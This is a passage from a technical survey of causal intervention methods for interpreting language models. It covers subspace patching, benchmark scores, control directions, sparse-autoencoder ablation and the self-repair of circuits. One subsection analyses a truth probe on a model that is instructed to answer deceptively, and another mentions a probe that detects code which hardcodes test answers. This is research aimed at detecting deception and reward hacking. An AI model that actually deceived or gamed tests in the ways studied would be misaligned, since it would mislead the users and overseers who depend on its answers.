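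The multi-task versions train on both requirements by adding a loss for changes to the other attributes. Ordinary DAS found a subspace for the continent that also changed the time zone 62% of the time, and multi-task training greatly reduced such effects. It separated language from continent, but country and language remained entangled, as did latitude and longitude. Huang and colleagues suggest that changing one entangled attribute unavoidably affects the other. This is plausible for country and language, since a model may infer the language from the country. The change in language would then be part of how the model answers rather than a fault in the subspace.

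Later benchmarks adopted this test. *SAEBench* (2025) applies the Cause and Iso scores to sparse autoencoder features. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has several tasks, including one that uses cities from RAVEL. Half of the questions in that task are about the attribute that the patch targets, and half are about another attribute. The table gives the percentage of expected answers at each method's best layer.

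| Method | Gemma 2 2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama 3.1 8B: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Mask over neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask over PCA directions | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Mask over sparse features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

Here too, making no intervention gives the expected answer about half the time, or more often if the two cities share a continent. DAS scores well above that level for continents but only moderately above it for countries. Mueller and colleagues conclude that sparse features were no better than individual neurons for this purpose. DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it learns its directions from the expected answers, while the masks can only select from existing features.

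Tanyel and Ayvaz note that whole-state patching is expected to fail on such pairs because it also changes the other attributes. It is still a reference for how large an effect should be, but not for how selective it should be.

MIB's multiple-choice task shows how to separate a decision from the word that expresses it. Suppose the base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question uses K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. A patch that carries the position of the right option should change the answer from C to A, while a patch that carries the answer letter should change it to D. If both questions used the same labels, the two patches should produce the same answer. In Gemma 2 2B, copying the whole activation produced the answer expected from transferring the letter 100% of the time at the best layer, but it produced the answer expected from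 transferring the position at most 77% of the time. DAS reached 97% for the letter and 93% for the position.

Mueller and colleagues tested for a hypothesised carry variable in two-digit addition, but their results were at chance in Gemma and reached at most 65% in Llama. They suggest that the models may have no such variable or may represent it nonlinearly.

MIB excludes questions that the model gets wrong, so it cannot show what drives the model's errors. Muratore and Mathis take their training targets from the model's own probabilities, whether or not its answer is right. For questions about another attribute, the target is the base run's original split of probability between the valid answers, which is stricter than requiring the same top answer. On MIB, their method performed about as well as supervised training with the same amount of data and did not need hand-built pairs. On science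 questions, it tracked the model's own answers better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did.

### Matched controls

A selective effect should also be larger than the effect of a comparable edit. The usual control is an isotropic random direction, meaning one drawn uniformly from all possible directions. This control is weak because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others.

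Suppose an activation has 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 100 along ten of them and 1 along each of the rest. The average variance is about 2, so ablating an isotropic random direction removes about 2 units of variance. Ablating one of the ten main directions removes 100. The second edit may do more damage simply because it removes fifty times as much variance, whatever the direction represents.

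Steering has a similar problem even when both vectors have the same length. To first order, adding a random unit vector in $D$ dimensions typically changes the margin by $\|g\|/\sqrt{D}$, where $g$ is the margin's gradient. With 2,048 dimensions, that is about a 45th of the largest possible change. A direction for tense or text length with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient would have 4.5 times the typical random effect. Beating random directions therefore rules out noise of that size but doesn't show that the effect is specific to sentiment.

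Srivastav's controls were also isotropic random vectors. In Qwen, they had a far smaller effect than the language direction. Srivastav chose that direction from 150 high-variance directions, so another of the 150 would be a stronger control. In Llama's late layers, even the random vectors caused some drift between languages.

What a control should match depends on the intervention:

- For steering, the control vector should have the same length as the tested one and act at the same layers and tokens.
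- For mean ablation, the control direction should have the same variance as the tested one, which also makes the average squared size of the two edits equal.
- For a subspace, the control should match both the number of dimensions and the total variance. Fadnavis and colleagues matched only the dimensions.

Two edits of equal size can have effects of different sizes in later layers. Vardhan and Teja compared rotating the activations with rescaling them. Both edits moved the activations by 5 units at layer 8, but by the final layer the rotated activations were 124 units from their original values and the rescaled ones were 39. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding a small one mostly rotates it. If the tested direction is close to that of the average activation, adding it mostly changes the activation's length, so adding a random vector of the same size is a different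 kind of edit.

Steering along directions for irrelevant properties tests specificity more directly. A researcher could steer the model along directions for tense, length or topic as it processes the movie reviews, using directions found with the same method and number of examples as the tested direction. Galeone and colleagues used 100 random directions of equal length and ten built from the output matrix's rows for unrelated pairs of tokens. None of them affected the code fences around the JSON output. The ten are more informative than the random directions because they were built the same way as the tested direction.

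Another control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. This is useful for mean differences because, with random labels, the difference between the class averages varies most along the directions in which the activations vary most. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the activations' variance along a shuffled difference is typically about 50 instead of 2. The shuffled difference is usually much shorter than the real one, so it has to be rescaled to the same length before steering.

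### Searching over layers and strengths

Researchers usually try many layers and intervention strengths and report the best result, which makes chance findings more likely. If there is no real effect, 100 independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one false positive.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A search over 26 layers and ten strengths includes 260 tests, so the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00019. Ranking the tested direction against 100 random directions can't give a $p$-value below $1/101$, or about 0.01, even if the tested direction beats them all. Reaching the corrected threshold would take about 5,200 random directions.

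Results at neighbouring layers and strengths tend to be similar, so this correction is often stricter than necessary. A researcher can instead run the same search for every control direction and compare the best result for the tested direction with the best result for each control. This accounts for the search without assuming independent tests, and 100 controls are then enough for a 5% threshold.

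Researchers can also choose the direction, layer and strength on one set of inputs and test that single choice on another. The second set must differ from the first in whatever respect the result is meant to generalize. Huang and colleagues hold out entities in one version of their test and prompt wordings in the other, and Mueller and colleagues keep a test set private so that other researchers cannot tune their methods on it. Test inputs that share words are not independent evidence. If 240 test reviews combine 30 adjectives with eight verbs, an unusual response to one adjective affects eight reviews at once. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling adjectives and verbs rather than individual reviews.

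## Intervening on sparse features

A direction found with a probe or a mean difference may combine several properties. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are finer units, and a researcher can switch off a few and keep the rest.

### Encoder, decoder and error

The encoder multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix, adds an offset and sets most of the results to zero. The values that remain are the strengths $f_i$ of the active features:

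$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results, and whatever it fails to reproduce is the error $\varepsilon$:

$$h = \hat h + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Types of SAE differ in the function $\sigma$. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values. Training reduces the error, and ReLU SAEs usually add a penalty on the sum of the strengths so that few features are active. The penalty also makes the strengths too small. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a small synthetic network by keeping the features that each SAE had selected and re-optimising only their strengths. The strengths rose by 22.5% on average in the SAE with the penalty and did not change in the TopK SAE. If a strength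 is too small, the rest of that feature's contribution ends up in the error.

The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder determines the direction it adds. Because their weights are separate, a feature can have the right direction and still fail to activate when it should.

### Two ways to switch off a feature

The first way is to subtract the chosen features' contributions from the original activation:

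$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i.$$

The other method is to set the features' strengths to zero, run the decoder and replace the activation with the result. This gives $\hat h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$, which also lacks the reconstruction error.

Suppose the margin on a review is $+3$. Replacing the activation with its full reconstruction lowers the margin to $+1.8$, and switching off a feature in that reconstruction lowers it further, to $+1.4$. Compared with the original run, switching off the feature seems to lower the margin by 1.6, but 1.2 of that drop comes from leaving out the reconstruction error.

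Adding the error back solves the problem and makes the edit identical to subtraction. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses this version. Another solution is to take the unedited reconstruction as the baseline, which *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) does in its main analysis. The two solutions remove the same vector but start from different activations, so their effects can differ because the later layers are nonlinear. Subtraction tests more directly how the model normally reaches its answer, because its baseline is the unmodified model.

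### Clamping and steering

Clamping sets a feature's strength to a chosen value $c$:

$$h' = h + (c - f_i)\,d_i.$$

Ablation is clamping at $c = 0$. For other values of $c$, even the sign of the edit depends on the input. For example, clamping a feature at 5 adds 5 units if it was off and removes 3 if its strength was 8. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, avoids this dependence by adding the same multiple of $d_i$ in every context.

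*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) adds the vector $\alpha\, m_i d_i$, where $m_i$ is the feature's highest strength in the paper's dataset and $\alpha$ is 2 or −2. Steering with a negative $\alpha$ differs in kind from ablation, because it subtracts the vector even when the feature is off, as if the feature had a negative strength, which it can't have.

### Ranking features before testing them

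An SAE often has tens of thousands of features, too many to ablate one at a time on every input. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If $g$ is the gradient of the margin $M$ with respect to the activation, then to first order, switching off feature $i$ changes the margin by

$$-f_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i} = -f_i\, g^\top d_i.$$

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature. The estimate depends on both the gradient and the feature's strength. Ablating a feature with a gradient of 2 and a strength of 0 has no effect, while ablating one with a gradient of 0.1 and a strength of 20 changes the margin by about 2.

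In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that these estimates were accurate in Pythia-70M except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where they were too small. A version that uses gradients at ten points between the original value and the replacement takes more compute but was much more accurate in those places. With either version, the final test needs inputs that were not used for the ranking.

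### The occupation classifier

Marks and colleagues used such rankings to build circuits, which are graphs whose nodes are features and error terms. For subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. But each error term is a whole vector rather than a single feature, and removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted the model.

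They then applied the method to a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse. In its training data, every professor was male and every nurse female, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession. Their procedure, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the language model's activations for the biased data.
2. Find the features with the largest estimated effects on its output.
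3. Have a person inspect them and pick out those irrelevant to profession.
4. Switch those features off and, optionally, retrain the classifier on the edited activations.

The table gives percentages on balanced data. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches gender, which would be 50% if gender had no influence. The last column is the accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession.

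| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The fall from 87.4 to 54.0 is good evidence that the original classifier relied on gender through these features. The retrained classifier's score is weaker evidence that gender information is gone, because gender and profession coincide in the training data and the classifier could succeed by using profession alone even if gender remained readable. The experiment also tests a classifier trained on top of a language model, not the model's own answers.

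Later work has refined the method. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar accuracy with a faster procedure that selects fewer features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used specialised SAEs, which raised profession accuracy by 1.7% and recovered features that had previously been part of the error.

### Targeted damage to probes

*SAEBench* turned this experiment into two scores for comparing SAEs. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a biased probe, ablates the features most associated with the unwanted property and measures how much accuracy returns:

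$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

Applied to the profession accuracies above, this gives $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$ for SHIFT without retraining.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. It trains one probe per class, for example one per profession, and ablates the features that matter most to one of them. The score is the targeted probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop of the others, averaged over the classes. If the nurse probe loses 30 points and the others lose 4 on average, the difference for that class is 26 points. The score measures how selectively the ablation affects the probes. Neither score tests whether the language model uses the property, or whether a refitted probe could still decode it.

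*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that SCR and TPP are also poor measures of an SAE's quality. Across five random seeds on the same SAE, TPP with 50 ablated features averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. With 500 ablated features, both scores fell as the SAE's training progressed. On synthetic data, SCR with many ablated features was negatively correlated with how well the SAE had recovered the data's known features. Chanin recommends against using either score to evaluate SAEs. A large targeted effect can still be informative about a particular probe, as in the occupation experiment.

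### Splitting a probe's score

An SAE also divides a probe's score into parts. Substituting the sum of features for $h$ gives

$$w^\top h + b = \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top \varepsilon + \text{const}.$$

The term $w^\top d_i$ is the feature's alignment with the probe. Multiplying it by the feature's strength gives the feature's contribution to the score, which helps the probe separate the classes only if it differs between them. Three invented features illustrate this.

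| Feature | Alignment | Average strength, favourable | Average strength, unfavourable | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 1.80 |

Feature A ranks first by alignment and feature C ranks last, but C accounts for nearly all of the gap between the classes because A rarely fires and B fires equally for both.

An SAE's reconstruction error can matter more to a probe than any feature. Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe on Qwen3-8B that separates correct code from code that hardcodes the answers to visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin, leaving 74% in the error. Ablating 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the original activation. Researchers should therefore check how much of a probe's margin the reconstruction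 preserves before ablating features.

### A truth probe under an instruction to deceive

In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the features most aligned with a probe drive the model's answers. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had to respond deceptively to statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. Half of the statement categories were negated versions of the others. They took layer 20 activations at the last prompt token and used an SAE with 16,384 features.

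They ranked the features twice, first by the absolute value of their alignment with the truth probe and then by the average absolute gradient of the True/False margin with respect to each feature's strength. The top 16 features on the two lists had two in common. The top 200 had 22 in common, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance, but the rank correlation over all features was only 0.10.

"Shared" features rank high for both alignment and gradient, while "probe-only" features rank high for alignment but not for gradient. The researchers also trained a sparse mask, which selects features whose actual contributions reproduce the probe's score. Each row of the table shows the effect of subtracting 16 features. The probe's response is the relative change in its score.

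| Features removed | Answers flipped | Probe's response |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Probe-only features also flipped about 6% of the answers, but changed the probe's score by 0.24. Every answer was still either True or False. The shared features made up 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the most aligned features, so the shared features' larger effect on the answers did not come from a larger edit.

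The researchers chose the shared features partly by their gradient on the margin that decides the answer, which gives these features an advantage over the probe-only ones. But the features with the highest gradients flipped only 5.4%, fewer than the shared features, so alignment with the probe also adds something. However, the gradient ranking ignores how strongly each feature activates, so it may include features that hardly ever fire. Ranking by gradient times activation would have been a stronger comparison, but Tiwari and colleagues don't report it.

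They suggest that the shared features work well because they are both active and aligned. Neither ranking measures activity, so the selection method doesn't establish this. Inactivity can't fully explain why the most aligned features have a weak effect, because removing them changes the activation considerably. Some of them may fire equally on true and false statements, and some may cancel others because the ranking ignores signs. Cancellation did occur among the shared features, where removing 96 flipped 31% of the answers but removing 126 flipped only 10%.

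The mask is the most informative comparison. It uses the probe's score and the activations but not the model's answers, yet its 16 features flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole truth direction did (18.1%). They also changed the probe's score the most. So the features that make up most of the probe's score affect the answers here, and only ranking by alignment alone fails to find them.

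The gap between shared and probe-only features depends on the test. The abstract reports rates of up to 27% for shared features and 6% for probe-only ones, but the 27% comes from ablating 54 features. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and ablated 28 features on the other half, the rates were 12.2% and 8.5%.

In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from True to False. The model had originally answered True 710 times, so about 80 of the 90 flips would have gone in that direction even if True and False answers had been equally likely to change. This imbalance could explain most of the consistency that Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign that the features are causal.

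The flips could come from a shift in answer bias. If half of the 800 statements are true, the reported accuracies imply that the model originally answered True to 79% of true statements and 98% of false ones, and to 62% and 96% after the ablation. That gives a $d'$ of 1.35 before and 1.40 after. By this estimate, the ablation moved every margin towards False by about half a standard deviation and left the model's ability to separate true from false statements intact. The AUROC of the margins would measure that ability directly.

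Tiwari and colleagues tested one model, one layer and one SAE, and they caution that the features may not be a general mechanism for deception. The effect varied by subject, reaching 24.3% of answers for Spanish–English translations.

### Why one property may need many features

Feature splitting is one reason ablating a single feature may have little effect. An SAE may have separate features for favourable adjectives, favourable verbs and praise of actors, with no single feature for sentiment.

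Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for praise and another for the word "incredible". Both should fire on "incredible", but training for sparsity favors using one feature instead of two. Training can add the praise direction to the "incredible" feature, so that the general feature no longer fires on that word. The general feature would still look like a praise feature on most reviews, but ablating it would not remove the praise signal from "incredible". *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes how SAEBench detects absorption with a spelling task. The benchmark identifies the main features for a word's first letter, then looks for other features that align with a probe for that letter and fire in their place.

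Finally, part of the property may be in the error, where no feature ablation can reach it.

Bal studied features that have the right direction but never fire. The test network represents 32 known properties in eight dimensions, 22 of them well. Bal matched each of the 22 to the closest direction in an SAE, then presented the property alone and checked whether the matched feature fired. In a poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) never fired, compared with 2 (9%) in a good one. Those 2 had almost exactly the right direction, apart from its sign.

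The 77% is a share of all 22 matches, although the abstract describes it as a share of features that passed the usual similarity test, a cosine of at least 0.90. Few features pass that test in an SAE with these settings. When Bal retrained the poor SAE with a more reproducible procedure, 18 features passed and 3 of them (17%) never fired.

The two failures in the good SAE occurred because the network stored some pairs of properties as opposite directions on one axis, and the SAE learned only one feature for each of these axes. Feature strengths can't be negative, so each feature fires for only one property of its pair. For one pair, ablating the feature had no effect on the property it doesn't fire for, but steering in the negative direction raised that property's output 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. Bal calls such a feature read-inert but not write-inert.

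Sentiment could behave the same way if a model stores favourable and unfavourable as opposite directions. We can't learn anything about unfavourable reviews by ablating a feature that fires only on favourable ones, even if the model uses the same axis to classify both.

Bal also audited an SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts. Only seven passed a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of those never fired. This sample is too small to estimate a rate.

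Ablating features in groups partly solves the problem of properties being split across several features. In a classification task from Hoang and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B has to learn from examples in the prompt which label goes with which pair of trigger words. They selected features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts and ablated them together, adding back the SAE's reconstruction error. With a TopK SAE, removing nine features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar firing rates and strengths left it at 93.6% on average. With a ReLU SAE, removing 25 features lowered accuracy only to 76.5%, so how much of a computation a group captures depends on the SAE.

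### How consistent a feature's effects are

Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same direction, but the effect on the output can change with the context. Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes to all the logits. Of the 10,632 features that were selected for changing a city's country and had enough data, only 25 changed the logits in a single consistent direction. Three of the 239 features selected from four tasks that rely on instructions or examples in the prompt also had a consistent effect.

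This is less discouraging for classification than it may seem. A feature that helps to copy words should raise a different logit depending on the word being copied. When there are two fixed answers, a feature only needs a consistent effect on the difference between their logits, and it could have one even if its effects on the rest of the vocabulary vary widely.

Duan studied 300 features in each of four models to see whether researchers can predict a feature's side effects before they steer with it. The study uses two measures, stability and collateral. Stability is the average absolute cosine between the change in the logits in each context and the average change. Collateral is the number of later features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. Duan predicted both from properties such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, then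 used new text to test the features with the best and worst predictions.

| Model | Stability, best / worst | Collateral, best / worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The predictions helped with both measures in GPT-2 small, with stability in Pythia and with collateral in the two larger models. The differences were mostly modest, and the most useful predictor varied between models, so a screening rule from one model may not work in another. The stability measure also ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that raised the margin in half of the contexts and lowered it in the other half could score well despite being useless for controlling a classification.

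### The case for steering instead of ablation

Danilov and colleagues preferred steering to ablation in their study of how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant and the characters it plays, for two reasons. Other features may carry the same information, so removing one understates the group's role. The model also attends to the same information at several tokens, and can recover at one position what an ablation removes at another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they associated with it. Steering adds the feature's direction instead, which avoids both problems because the added signal takes effect even if other copies of the information exist.

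A null result from ablating one feature is weak evidence, but an effect from steering may also come from the size of the edit. Danilov and colleagues steered at every token with twice the feature's peak strength. They counted a feature as passing if the same effect appeared in at least 10 of 12 outputs in two or more groups of prompts. When they repeated the test with 50 random directions per layer, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions also passed at the three layers they studied.

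Most random directions had no consistent effect across the groups of prompts, and none made the characters behave like the assistant, as some real features did. The kind of effect was therefore more informative than whether there was one. A True or False answer can't show different kinds of effect, so the comparison has to use the size and sign of the change in the margin, at strengths that the feature reaches on ordinary inputs.

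Researchers still have to remove a feature to find out whether the model's ordinary answers depend on it. They also have to remove the other features that carry the same property, and do so at every token where any of these features fire.

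## When the information is spread over many components

The copy of a signal that survives an ablation may be in a different component. Suppose two components each carry a sentiment signal of 2 on a favourable review, and the margin is the larger of the two minus 1:

$$M = \max(s_1, s_2) - 1.$$

Setting either signal to zero leaves the margin at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to −1. Neither component seems to matter when tested alone, although the answer depends entirely on the pair.

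### Redundant, required and added signals

If the model needs both signals, the margin could be the smaller of the two minus 1. If it adds them, the margin could be their average minus 1. All three rules give the same answer on the ordinary review but respond differently to interventions.

| Intervention | Redundant (larger) | Jointly required (smaller) | Added (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | +1 |
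| Remove one signal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remove both | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Remove both, then restore one | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Patching that corrupts one signal at a time therefore finds both of the jointly required signals and neither of the redundant ones, while restoring one at a time does the reverse. Both methods find signals that the model adds together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves this for circuits built from these three kinds of combination. It also notes that most automated searches rely on corrupting signals, so they can't recover every branch of a redundant group.

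A single ReLU can create redundancy. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the example $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, which equals 1 if either input is 1 and 0 if both are 0. None of the paper's three search methods found both inputs. When both inputs are 1, the gradient with respect to each is 0, so attribution patching would also rank them last.

A researcher can measure redundancy by taking the loss from removing both signals and subtracting the losses from removing each one alone. In the table, the result is $2 - (0 + 0) = 2$ for redundant signals, $2 - (2 + 2) = -2$ for jointly required signals and $2 - (1 + 1) = 0$ for signals whose effects add. In Tigges and colleagues' stories about parties, patching the words and the commas together reduced the margin by the sum of their separate effects, so the model seems to add these two sources rather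 than use them redundantly. But Tigges and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed, which would hide any redundancy that works through attention.

### Four reasons for a null result

In the simplest case, copies of the signal exist at several positions or layers. Ablating them together reveals this, but the larger edit is more likely to cause general damage, so the control must ablate an equally large group of unrelated directions. Testing every combination is also impractical, since 20 candidate sites have over a million subsets. Feature splitting creates the same problem within a single activation.

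Alternatively, later layers may recompute the signal from the words of the review. A refitted probe then cannot decode the signal at the edited layer but can decode it at a later one, as in the amnesic probing experiments on BERT. Recomputation is likely if removing the signal from every position of one layer leaves the answer unchanged, but repeating the edit at every later layer changes it. However, the damage from repeated edits accumulates, as in the concept scrubbing of Pythia 6.9B, and could itself change the answer, so researchers should compare the result with erasing random subspaces at the same layers.

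Later components may also change what they contribute after an ablation. Suppose a backup adds nothing while the main component is active but adds 2 when it is missing. Freezing the backup at its output from the ordinary run stops it from compensating, which exposes the loss. In the redundant example above, freezing the second signal at its usual value of 2 makes no difference, so the test distinguishes compensation from an existing copy. However, freezing mixes activations from an ordinary run with those from an ablated one. Freezing a component that normally passes on the removed signal can put the signal back, so researchers should freeze selected components and compare them with others that did not respond to the ablation.

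A linear edit may miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. A nonlinear probe on the edited activations can detect what remains without disturbing the model. But a flexible probe can learn the labels itself, as Hewitt and Liang's MLP did, and its success does not show that the model uses the information. Testing whether the model uses it requires a nonlinear edit, which can be much less selective than a linear one, as in Canby and colleagues' comparison on BERT's last layer.

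### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known case of compensation comes from a task in which the model completes a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small does this with 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate these three, other heads take over. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the ablation lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

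McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour between whole attention layers in factual recall, where ablating one layer caused another to compensate. They also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token. The compensation surprised them because they had not trained the models with dropout, which switches off units at random and so encourages redundancy. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites their estimate that compensation makes up about 70% of the lost effect. One possible reason is that gradient descent itself tends to spread predictive power over several components, according to theoretical work summarised in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

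Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that self-repair also occurs on ordinary training text, in several families and sizes of model. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overcorrecting. One of the two causes they identified is the final normalisation, which divides the activation by its size. If an ablation shrinks the activation by 10%, the normalisation enlarges what remains by about 11%. The other cause is a sparse set of neurons that normally counteract the ablated head and do so less once it is removed.

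### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this last mechanism is the general explanation. Suppose a component adds 3 to the margin, and a later neuron reads its output and subtracts a third of it. Ablating the component lowers the margin by 2 instead of 3, because the neuron's contribution rises from −1 to 0. The neuron has only stopped subtracting, although it appears to repair a third of the loss. On this account, the loss of 2 correctly measures the component's net effect on the ordinary input but understates its direct effect of 3.

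To test the idea, they asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the asserted fact. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They then examined MLP neurons and attention directions whose outputs raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". They identified one neuron as the core of the verdict in Llama-3-8B, and two in each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

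They set each core neuron's activation to different points on a scale between its value on the base statement, $a_b$, and its value on the partner, $a_s$:

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a_b + a_s}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a_b - a_s}{2}.$$

A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between the two values, and −1 replaces it with the partner's value. Ordinary ablations also fall on this scale. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement and $+2$ for the false one. The same edit doubles the signal for both statements but also reverses it for the true one. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can still be large for pairs with a small difference between $a_b$ and $a_s$.

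Moving the core to $\lambda = -1$ removed between 52.7% (Llama) and 56.6% (Mistral) of the combined margin for the right answers on the two statements. The average margins still favoured the right answers in all four models. Exchanging the statements completely would reverse both margins, a change of 200% on the same scale. The core's share of the total effect $T$ is therefore 26 to 28%, rather than the roughly half that Ahmad and colleagues conclude.

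They then measured how much each later direction contributed at each dose. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin for the right answer fell. A positive number means that the direction had supported the right answer, and a negative number means that it had opposed it. Between $\lambda = -1$ and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

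$$E_r(\lambda) = b_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which the paper calls counterweights, and positive for the 16 that pass the core's signal on. In Gemma, the contribution of a neuron that promotes "wrong" went from −2.1 at the ordinary dose to $+1.1$ at $\lambda = -1$. The same opposition to the core can explain the positive value, because the core's signal now points to the wrong answer and opposing it helps the right one. Such responses vary greatly in size. The contribution of Llama's main counterweight rose only from −0.10 to $+0.04$, while moving the core lowered the combined margin by 4.1.

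Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence against a backup that switches on suddenly within that range, though they note that another smooth curve might fit as well. Beyond $\lambda = -1$ the responses level off. The final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

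They also compared the slopes with the model's weights. The slope tended to be steeper when a core neuron's output direction more closely matched the weights with which a later direction reads the residual stream, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This suggests that the connection exists before any ablation. The match predicted the direction's ordinary effect about as well, so it is not specific to compensation.

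In the models with two core neurons, moving both changed the later directions more than moving either alone. The paper reports that at low doses the joint response exceeded the sum of the separate ones, as it would if each neuron could partly stand in for the other. This holds in Mistral, but in Gemma the joint response at $\lambda = -1$ averaged 0.43, slightly less than the sum of the separate responses (0.34 + 0.13 = 0.47).

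The results cover one task, at one answer token, on statements the models judged correctly. The researchers also chose directions with recognisable truth words, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components. In GPT-2 small's name task, the contributions of seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed a line, all with negative slopes. But a negative slope only means that a contribution grows as the core signal weakens, and it may already have been positive. The known backup heads' combined direct contribution was 0.57 before the name movers were removed and tripled afterwards, which is hard to describe as only a release of opposition. However, direct contributions leave out effects through later layers, so the two sets of measurements could still be compatible.

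### Finding the backups

To ablate backups together with the main components, researchers first have to find them. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. Their method, conditional co-ablation, has four steps:

1. Ablate each candidate in the intact model and measure the effect.
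2. Ablate the main components, which the researcher has to specify.
3. With those still missing, ablate each candidate again.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

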